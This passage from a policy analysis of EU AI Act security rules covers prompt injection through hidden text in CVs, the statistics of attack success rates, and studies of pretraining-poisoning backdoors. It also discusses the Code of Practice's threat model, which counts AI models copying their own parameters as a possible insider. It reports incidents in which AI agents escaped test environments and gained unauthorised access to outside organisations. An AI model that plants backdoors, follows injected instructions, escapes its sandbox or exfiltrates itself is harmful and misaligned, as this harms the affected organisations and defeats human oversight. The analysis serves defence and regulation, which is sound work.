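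Defences need to be tested with the same care. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100 but flagged more than 9,000 CVs in total. The other two flagged far fewer honest applicants but caught only seven and five of the altered CVs. If a provider reported only the share of attacks caught, DataSentinel would look like the best of the three, even though its false alarms make it the least usable.

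Image classifiers are easier to measure because a tester can measure how much an image has been changed. In the best-known setting of RobustBench, a public benchmark that began in 2020, an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The benchmark lists clean and robust accuracy side by side, so a developer can't use a gain in one to hide a loss in the other. Nasr and colleagues note that automated attacks are also more reliable on images than on language models. But real attackers don't keep to this limit, as the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier show. No comparable limit exists for a CV, because one added sentence can matter more than a complete change of layout.

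### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust necessarily reduces its accuracy. Nolte and colleagues cite studies that found lower accuracy after robustness training, and other researchers who think a model can be both robust and accurate.

The argument for a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack is that some information, such as the keywords in a CV, is both useful and easy to manipulate, so a model that ignores it becomes safer but less accurate. The argument against is that people are both accurate and hard to fool in many tasks. A person can recognise a cat in a noisy photograph because cats and dogs differ in far more than a few pixels. A model that loses accuracy when it is made safer may therefore have too little data or a poor training method.

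For the recruitment tool, the effect on accuracy probably depends on the defence. Mu and colleagues found that adding an instruction to reject cheats lowered the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points but increased false rejections by 12.5%. Training a model to spot foreign instructions lowered the success rate by 15.4 points and increased false rejections by 10.4%. Removing text that is invisible on the page should barely reduce accuracy, because such text rarely contains anything an honest applicant needs. However, Zhang and colleagues found that decorative text and fragments of watermarks sometimes falsely triggered their detectors.

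A provider should therefore measure accuracy on clean inputs before and after adding a defence, and count how many honest applicants the defence harms. It shouldn't cite the trade-off in general terms to excuse a weak defence.

### What no successes in 300 attempts mean

Suppose the provider tries 300 injections and none works. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

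Even an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both their detectors had cleared, and found no hidden text. By the same arithmetic, the detectors could still have missed almost 3%, or about 1,800 CVs. They had found only about 720 genuine cases in that group of applicants, so the check does not rule out that they missed more than they caught. They rightly do not claim that they missed none, and describe their estimate of 1% as a lower bound.

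The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and in tests of this kind they often aren't. If the provider puts ten phrases into 30 CVs each, and success depends only on the phrase, it has made only ten independent attempts. If all ten fail, that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Using 300 distinct phrases helps, but not if one person wrote them all with the same idea in mind.

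The 1% limit applies to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, so it may not hold against an adaptive attacker. For example, an applicant who buys a phrase from a CV-writing service is using the best of many attempts, and that phrase's success rate may be very different from the average. More tests of the same kind would make the limit more precise but would not make it apply to this applicant. The provider should therefore report how many attacks its testers ran and how hard they tried to find better ones.

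### Poisoning that ordinary tests miss

Testing for poisoning is harder because the tester doesn't know what triggers the bad behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016%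 of the training data.

Souly and colleagues give good reason, at least for simple behaviour, to drop the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. That assumption implied that large models would be very hard to poison. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. But they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant.

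Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, on data of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name. In the largest model, the backdoor worked in 50.9% of individual attempts. With 32 attempts at each request, it worked at least once for 92.7% of requests.

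Both figures are correct, and the difference between them shows why every report should state the number of attempts. The attempts on each request were not independent. If they had been, each with a 50.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 would almost always have succeeded. The backdoor evidently failed on some requests however often the team repeated them.

The attacks in the two studies required very different numbers of documents. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried took 2,500 documents, so 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, the agent ran the command for only 1.4% of requests. The finding that 250 documents are enough may therefore not extend to more complex behaviour. It is also uncertain how easily an attacker could get so much text into a training set, though *Pretraining Data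 Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points to one route, adding content to web pages that other people run.

For a provider that licenses its model, the most worrying result is that poisoning is hard to detect. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The provider of the recruitment tool could test thousands of ordinary CVs and find nothing if none contained the attacker's trigger phrase. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do than to search for the trigger. The recruitment tool takes few actions, so the nearest equivalent is a second check on unusually high scores.

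### Success rates in current agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments on prompt injection, a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In the test scenarios, the models wrote code, used a computer or called other software. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including some against every model, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

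These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 90% that Nasr and colleagues report, because the two studies count different things. The competition counts every attempt, including those by beginners and those that participants made while still looking for a method. Nasr and colleagues mostly report how often an attack worked after they had optimised it. Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 independent attempts. A patient person could make that many attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make them faster.

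Newer models have since replaced those in the competition. The organisers planned to repeat it regularly because fixed benchmarks soon become outdated. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, they had held six rounds by August 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several large developers as partners. Repeated rounds suit a system whose risk changes when attackers learn something new. A provider that relies on a licensed model should at least repeat its own tests whenever the developer updates it.

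### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The risk from an attack depends on how often people try it as well as how often it succeeds, so a success rate alone doesn't measure risk. The employer in the earlier example fills 1,000 jobs a year and receives 300 applications for each. In the more recent of hireEZ's two datasets, about 0.1% of CVs contained a hidden instruction and about 1% contained hidden skills or experience. If instructions worked 1% of the time and hidden skills 10% (both rates are invented), the employer would get about three manipulated scores a year from instructions and 300 from hidden skills. The provider would gain much more by dealing with hidden skills, even if injected instructions are the better-known threat.

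The measured shares also show that assuming 15 attackers per job, as in the earlier example, is pessimistic. That number could become realistic if a working phrase spread online, so the provider should calculate the risk for that case too.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will succeed. They divide the safeguards around a language model into layers, from the form where users enter text to the people who act on the output, and add another for monitoring incidents and updating the other layers. On this view, the provider should show both how rarely the model is fooled and what happens afterwards.

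Layers of defence can reduce risk a lot, but multiplying their failure rates can overstate the protection. Suppose a filter misses 10% of injections, the model obeys 10% of those that reach it, and a recruiter overlooks half of the resulting errors. If the layers fail independently, 0.5% of injections succeed. If the model obeys every injection that passes the filter, 5% succeed. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could beat several guardrails at once, so the provider should test the layers together. A recruiter who compares the CV with the score is probably the most independent layer, because hidden text does not work on a person who cannot see it.

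### Why a legal pass mark is hard to set

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security without giving a figure, and these experiments help to explain why setting one would be difficult. A maximum attack success rate of 1% could be very strict or almost meaningless, depending on the attacks, the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and the definition of success. Even if a law or standard fixed all four, providers could still train their systems against the official attacks. Something similar happened with defences that did well on fixed benchmarks but failed when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Regulators can still choose a number, as China does for some tests of generative AI, but it measures performance on the test rather than security against a determined attacker.

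The right measure also varies between uses. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. In recruitment, a defence that wrongly rejects honest people harms the applicants it is meant to protect, so a pass mark for resisting attacks would also need a limit on false rejections.

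Imperfect tests are still useful for ranking systems and finding weak ones. In the competition, participants succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning gave a better rating in about 95% of attacks, wherever the attacker put the text. With more reasoning, it did so in 17% to 26% of attacks. Even with an imperfect benchmark, an authority can conclude that the model with minimal reasoning is unsuitable for hiring without strong safeguards.

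Rankings are less reliable when systems are closer together. Llama 3.1 was safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the attack was at the start of the profile's "About" section (19.1% against 30.7%), but much worse when it was at the end of the CV (35.6% against 13.7%). A provider that could choose where the attack was placed could therefore determine which of the two models ranked as safer.

A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one, so a law could require every tool to pass a minimum test while stating that a pass does not prove compliance. For the recruitment tool, the test might include white text, tiny print and hidden keywords. An authority could then quickly remove the worst products from the market and keep its experts for the harder cases.

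### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

The Commission's duty under Article 15(2) to encourage benchmarks is weak, because the paragraph sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to adopt a benchmark. Tamponi and colleagues read the paragraph as acknowledging that benchmarks are still lacking. It is unclear what the Commission's encouragement has produced, and providers should not plan on an official test for prompt injection before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

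Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to explain how a provider should choose its accuracy measure, especially when it then uses that measure to assess robustness. They also want guidance on Article 15(1), which requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Researchers often measure consistency by how much a result varies over time. A tool whose attack success rate is 1% for eleven months and 30% in the twelfth has a low average rate but would hardly count as consistent, and a single test before sale could not reveal the problem.

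The Commission could use the repeated prompt-injection competition as a model for a recruitment benchmark, but that competition tests general agents. A recruitment benchmark would need its own material: realistic CVs, attacks that applicants really use, and agreement on who deserved an interview. Reaching that agreement takes the most work. Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to judge each pair of job and candidate independently, and did this for only 61 pairs.

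## Security duties for general-purpose AI models

The recruitment tool's provider can test its product thoroughly, but it usually cannot change the language model inside, which belongs to another company. The AI Act makes the model's developer responsible for security only if the model carries systemic risk, and even then the duty mainly covers attacks that could cause harm on a very large scale.

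### What Article 55 requires

*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the Act's text, lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

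In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's *Recital 114* allows the provider's own staff or outsiders to do this, and calls for evaluations, especially before the model's first release.

The article does not define "adequate", but Recital 115 lists what providers should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. Much of this is conventional security, such as keeping intruders off the servers, but "circumvention of safety measures" describes a jailbreak. Unlike Article 15(5), the recital is not limited to attacks by third parties, so it also covers jailbreaks by authorised users.

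The security duty for general-purpose AI models is limited to protection against systemic risks. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A jailbreak that gets a model to help make a nerve agent could pose such a risk, but one that gets it to rank job applicants by age almost certainly does not.

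The hidden sentence in the CV probably falls outside Article 55 too. Prompt injection also works on small, old models, so the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities, although a lawyer could argue that it spreads at scale because one vulnerable model affects every hiring tool built on it. The case for applying Article 55 is stronger for agents, because an attacker who hijacks a frontier agent and uses it to break into a power company's network is exploiting abilities that weaker models lack.

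### What developers of smaller models owe

The line between the two tiers depends mainly on computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the threshold of 10²⁵. Such a model could rank CVs perfectly well.

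Its developer would have only the duties that the European Commission's *Article 53* sets for all general-purpose models: to provide technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and help them comply with the Act. A known tendency to follow injected instructions is surely a limitation, so the developer ought to disclose it. But the developer does not have to measure or reduce this tendency.

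If the model is open source and below the top tier, even the documentation duties do not apply. The recruitment tool's provider could then retrain the model itself, which is an advantage, but it might have no test results to start from. Retraining would rarely trigger the Article 53 duties either, because the European Commission treats companies that fine-tune a model as its providers only in exceptional cases.

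Without a robustness duty, many companies have to work around the same weakness separately. If 200 hiring tools use one model, 200 providers must each build filters against hidden text, and possibly none of them can correct the model itself. It would be cheaper for the developer to reduce the weakness once. However, the developer doesn't know every use of its model, and some products need behaviour that others must prevent. An assistant that works through a to-do list, for example, has to follow instructions in a document. A duty to test for prompt injection and disclose the results would largely avoid this problem, because each customer could judge the results for its own product.

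### The attackers named in the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Only its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns Article 55. The table compares that chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, with recital 115.

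| Threat | Closest words in recital 115 | Treatment in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | "model theft" | Security measures for the parameters |
| Accidental leak | "accidental model leakage" | Part of the definition of insider threats |
| Jailbreak | "circumvention of safety measures" | Safeguards must withstand it |
| Data poisoning | Securing "data sets" | Checks of training data for tampering |
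| Prompt injection | None that clearly fits | Not named |

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside groups without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The chapter describes the outside group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models, which might copy their own parameters out of the company.

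The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, even though they can spend far more than €1 million, and covers them only as "other expected threat actors". A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect them, but the chapter sets no minimum defence against them, and each company writes its own security goal.

The measures for protecting parameters are much more specific than anything in Article 15. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores the parameters, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They set up alerts for when someone copies the parameters to an unmanaged device. They also limit who can access the parameters, check staff backgrounds and run models inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to stop a model from acting on outside systems. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another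 that achieves the same objective.

Poisoning gets much less attention. The main measure is to check training data for signs of tampering. This is difficult because 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found.

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the exemption covers more models as free ones improve, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the gap between open and frontier models is narrowing. A company's commitment under the Code to protect a model could therefore lapse while many products still depend on it, although Article 55 itself contains no such exemption.

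### How signatories test their safeguards

Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove its restrictions. The chapter sets no maximum success rate for either attack. Each company defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and justifies the decision to the AI Office.

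The rules on how to test are more demanding. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, so only replaying a public list of old jailbreaks is not enough. They should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on the market, so a safeguard that survives four weeks of testing may still fail later.

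Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that the company has assessed. The company is also exempt if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not search very hard.

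After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the model and promise not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. These commitments protect researchers who find a new jailbreak. The recruitment tool's provider also benefits if the findings show how the underlying model fails.

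The chapter also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

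### Who signed and what it changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews reported its complaint that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

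Article 55 binds all of these companies if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, whether or not they signed the Code. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law, because under Article 55(2) only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity.

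The practical advantages may be larger than the legal one. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This carries some risk, because signing is only a promise and doesn't show how well a company protects its model.

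### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power in public on 11 September but said it was for "extreme cases".

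The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, which are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) does not name the companies. The consultancy Nemko Digital says the AI Office asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give external evaluators and how they respond to the evaluators' advice.

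The first hard cases involve models that attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and requested more information.

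*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model was still unreleased when it broke out, its developer could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development. The second reading fits the duty to test before release better, but it is less certain for a model that never reaches the market.

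As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a withdrawal. Enforcement began only four months earlier, which is a short time for a first case, and the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Staffing may be a more lasting problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people at the start. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

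Companies that build on general-purpose models can now use a dedicated channel to report alleged infringements by the models' providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The recruitment tool's provider could use this channel if its supplier withheld the required documentation. The tool's provider would have less to report if the supplier documented the model properly but the model still obeyed hidden text, because no duty in Article 53 covers that.

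### The planned EU evaluation capacity

Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, according to the Commission's July 2026 Action Plan. The Commission therefore plans to support an EU evaluation capacity from 2027 and will launch a call to set it up. This capacity must cover cybersecurity and will assess both what models can do and how well their safeguards work. The Commission will also propose criteria for external evaluators under the Code.

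This should make it harder for a signatory to claim that it could not find anyone qualified. It would also give the AI Office a source of expertise beyond its own small staff. But the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, so a good result will not certify a model. The plan also does not require providers to choose it over a competitor.

The capacity's usefulness against adversarial attacks depends on what it tests. Work on safeguards would naturally include jailbreaks. The plan mentions prompt injection and poisoning elsewhere, as risks that companies must handle under the AI Act, but it defines the capacity's task as assessing systemic risk. The evaluators could test resistance to injected instructions with little extra work, since they would already have access to the models. Companies that build on those models would benefit if the evaluators published the results.

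### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. The answers arrive through the same interface that paying customers use, so the developer doesn't need to break into a server. Distillation without permission closely resembles model extraction.

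In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation is common, and developers often use it on their own models, so the dispute is about permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, and a company that agreed to the terms and did so anyway would probably be in breach of contract. The developer could close that company's accounts or sue, though a judgment might be hard to enforce in China.

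It is much less clear that EU law treats distillation as a security breach. Recital 115 mentions "model theft", but the Code defines exfiltration of parameters as accessing or transferring them from secure storage. Distillation leaves the parameters where they are, so a company that discovers it would probably not have to report it within five days as a theft of parameters. The case for calling it a breach is stronger if the copier used false identities or stolen accounts, since the recital also mentions "unauthorised access".

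A provider that ignored large-scale distillation might also fail to mitigate a systemic risk from its own model, because the copier can reproduce the model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Limits on how many answers one customer can collect would help, and the Code already suggests such limits for interfaces with access to the parameters. But the Commission would have to show that the copying created a risk of the required scale, and commercial loss to an American developer would not be enough.

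Even if the Commission accepted this argument, Article 55 would require the provider of the original model to protect it but would not prohibit anyone from copying it. The copier has duties only if it offers its model in the EU. It must then publish a summary of its training content. On a natural reading, this summary should include answers from another company's model. That could expose the copying, but the Act does not make the copying unlawful.

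EU law therefore treats distillation mainly as a contract matter. From December 2027, Article 15 will require the recruitment tool's provider to address confidentiality attacks, including model extraction. Oddly, the developer of the far more valuable underlying model has no equally explicit duty.

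## EU cybersecurity strategy and incident reporting when AI is the target

The EU's cybersecurity strategy sets out where the EU will spend money and which problems its agencies will work on, rather than what companies must protect, which is left to laws. The current strategy treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders, rather than as a target. The EU's incident reporting rules cover some attacks on AI systems, but few were written with such attacks in mind.

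### The nine key actions of the 2026 Action Plan

The European Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026. The plan has three parts, each with three key actions.

| Part | Key actions | Closest link to attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making frontier AI safe and accessible | 1. An EU capacity to evaluate models; 2. A blueprint for access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities; 3. A platform for testing AI in security work | Evaluators will test models' safeguards |
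| Preparing for the age of AI | 4. Guidance on AI-powered threats and on the secure use of AI in security work; 5. Better management of vulnerabilities; 6. A campaign to patch critical open-source software | The guidance on secure use |
| Scaling up European AI for cybersecurity | 7. A "Grand Challenge" on AI that helps to fix vulnerabilities; 8. Computing capacity; 9. Training in the use of AI for cybersecurity | None |

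None of the nine is mainly about attacks on AI. The second part covers poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in one sentence, where the Commission tells companies to assess and mitigate them in line with the AI Act. This adds little for the provider of the recruitment tool, which must do so anyway from December 2027, and nothing for providers of spam filters or customer-service agents, which have no such duty. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short public summary, does not mention these attacks.

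Some of the money may still go to protecting AI. The Commission counts about €200 million in research and deployment funding for AI-enabled security technologies and "the cybersecurity of AI", but does not say how much goes to each. Three research projects due to start at the end of 2026 will develop AI that detects and responds to cyberattacks, "including adversarial AI attacks", which could mean attacks on AI or attacks that use it. The Commission will also set up a working group on the security risks of frontier AI in defence and in critical systems with civilian and military uses.

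The plan's main remedy is faster patching. The Commission wants manufacturers to fix flaws and critical organisations to install the fixes sooner, because AI now finds flaws faster than people repair them. This priority is sensible, since an attack on an unpatched hospital server can do more harm than a manipulated CV, and attackers with AI will find such servers more easily. But a patch rarely removes a weakness that a model learned in training. The Commission also asks member states to update their vulnerability disclosure policies to address AI-enabled exploitation, but does not ask them to cover flaws in the models themselves.

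The plan may even create new targets. Under Key Action 6, sponsors can lend AI tools to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Such tools read code and bug reports from strangers, so they are exposed to prompt injection for the same reason the recruitment tool is.

### The 2020 strategy and ENISA's work

The EU's 2020 cybersecurity strategy had a similar emphasis. It proposed a network of security centres that would use AI to detect attacks, and called for cybersecurity to be part of investment in key technologies, including AI. It had no programme against poisoning or evasion attacks, an omission that was easier to excuse then, two years before ChatGPT, than it is now.

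ENISA has paid more attention to AI as a target. Between 2020 and 2023 it published a survey of threats to AI systems, a guide to securing machine-learning algorithms, and a framework that adds AI-specific and sector-specific practices to ordinary cybersecurity. The guide, published in 2021, covers evasion and poisoning. All of this guidance is voluntary, and most of it predates agents that can send emails or run code.

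ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025* describes criminals and states using AI for phishing and malware, as well as attacks on the AI supply chain, such as tampered models that developers download. In the Action Plan, the Commission cites the report only on the use of AI by attackers, to support its statement that AI enables more automated and sophisticated attacks. ENISA could use the guidance under Key Action 4 to update its older advice on attacks against models, but the Commission has not explicitly asked for this.

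### Whether the existing laws are enough

The Commission holds that the AI Act, the CRA, NIS2 and DORA form a solid framework that, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments". On this view, the EU needs to implement its existing laws rather than write more.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) disagree in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, arguing that the EU has enough regulation but that it fits AI agents badly. EU rules concentrate on developers and on the state of a product when it enters the market. An agent's most dangerous behaviour may appear only later, when an organisation has connected it to email, files and outside tools. An attacker then doesn't need to break in, only to misdirect an agent that already has permission to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations to monitor agents while they run, log their actions,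 limit what they may do and be able to suspend them. They also want shared channels for reporting odd behaviour by agents, with ENISA in the lead.

The paper's examples are weaker than its argument. In January 2026, a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the other example, a coding error let Microsoft's Copilot summarise confidential emails for weeks. Neither was an attack on a model, and existing data security law covers both fairly well. The paper also understates the AI Act's requirements, since providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and monitor their systems for as long as they are in use.

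The criticism is much stronger for agents that are not high-risk, because no AI-specific security duty applies to them. The paper came out the day before the Action Plan, so it isn't a reply to the plan, but the plan contains neither the monitoring nor the reporting channels that the paper calls for. Checking whether the incident-reporting rules require anyone to report an attack is a practical test of the two positions.

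### Who must report what, and by when

NIS2 covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including health, energy, banking and public administration. They must manage risks to their networks and systems, which includes handling incidents, planning for disruption and checking the security of their suppliers. Senior management must approve these measures. The directive does not mention attacks on models, but a hospital that buys software containing a poisoned model has the kind of supplier problem NIS2 addresses.

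The table lists the reporting duties under NIS2 and the other main laws. A CSIRT is a national team that responds to cyber incidents.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadlines | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, Article 14 | Manufacturer to a CSIRT and ENISA | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident that affects the product's security | Warning within 24 hours and fuller notice within 72 hours. Final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available (vulnerability) or one month after the fuller notice (incident) | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
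| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisation in a critical sector to a CSIRT or authority | A significant incident | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report one month after that notice | Yes, where national law implements it |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm to its supervisor | A major IT incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of learning of it, update 72 hours later, final report one month after the update | Yes, since January 2025 |
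| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation that controls the data to the data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Yes, since 2018 |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer to the national authority | An incident that led, or might lead, to death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
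| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally yes, but probably without effect |

Reporting deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem, not when the attack happens. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that put people at high risk. It also proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under several of these laws. The proposal does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

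According to the European Parliament, most of the AI Act's remaining rules started to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 73, on incident reporting, is among them. The European Union postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter in July. That amendment does not delay Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but it does delay Article 6, which sets the test for whether a system is high-risk. The most natural reading is that providers of high-risk systems now have a duty to report, but that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. One could object that the legislators would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted that result, but it would be harsh to fine a company for failing to apply a classification that is not yet in force.

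Even after December 2027, the reporting duty will not cover many tools. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market applies to the whole Act, so the provider of a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 would not have to report incidents under Article 73 until the tool's design changed significantly. By contrast, the CRA's reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before its main requirements apply.

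Guidance is also late. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the final version had not appeared by late July 2026. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which leaves providers three months to use it.

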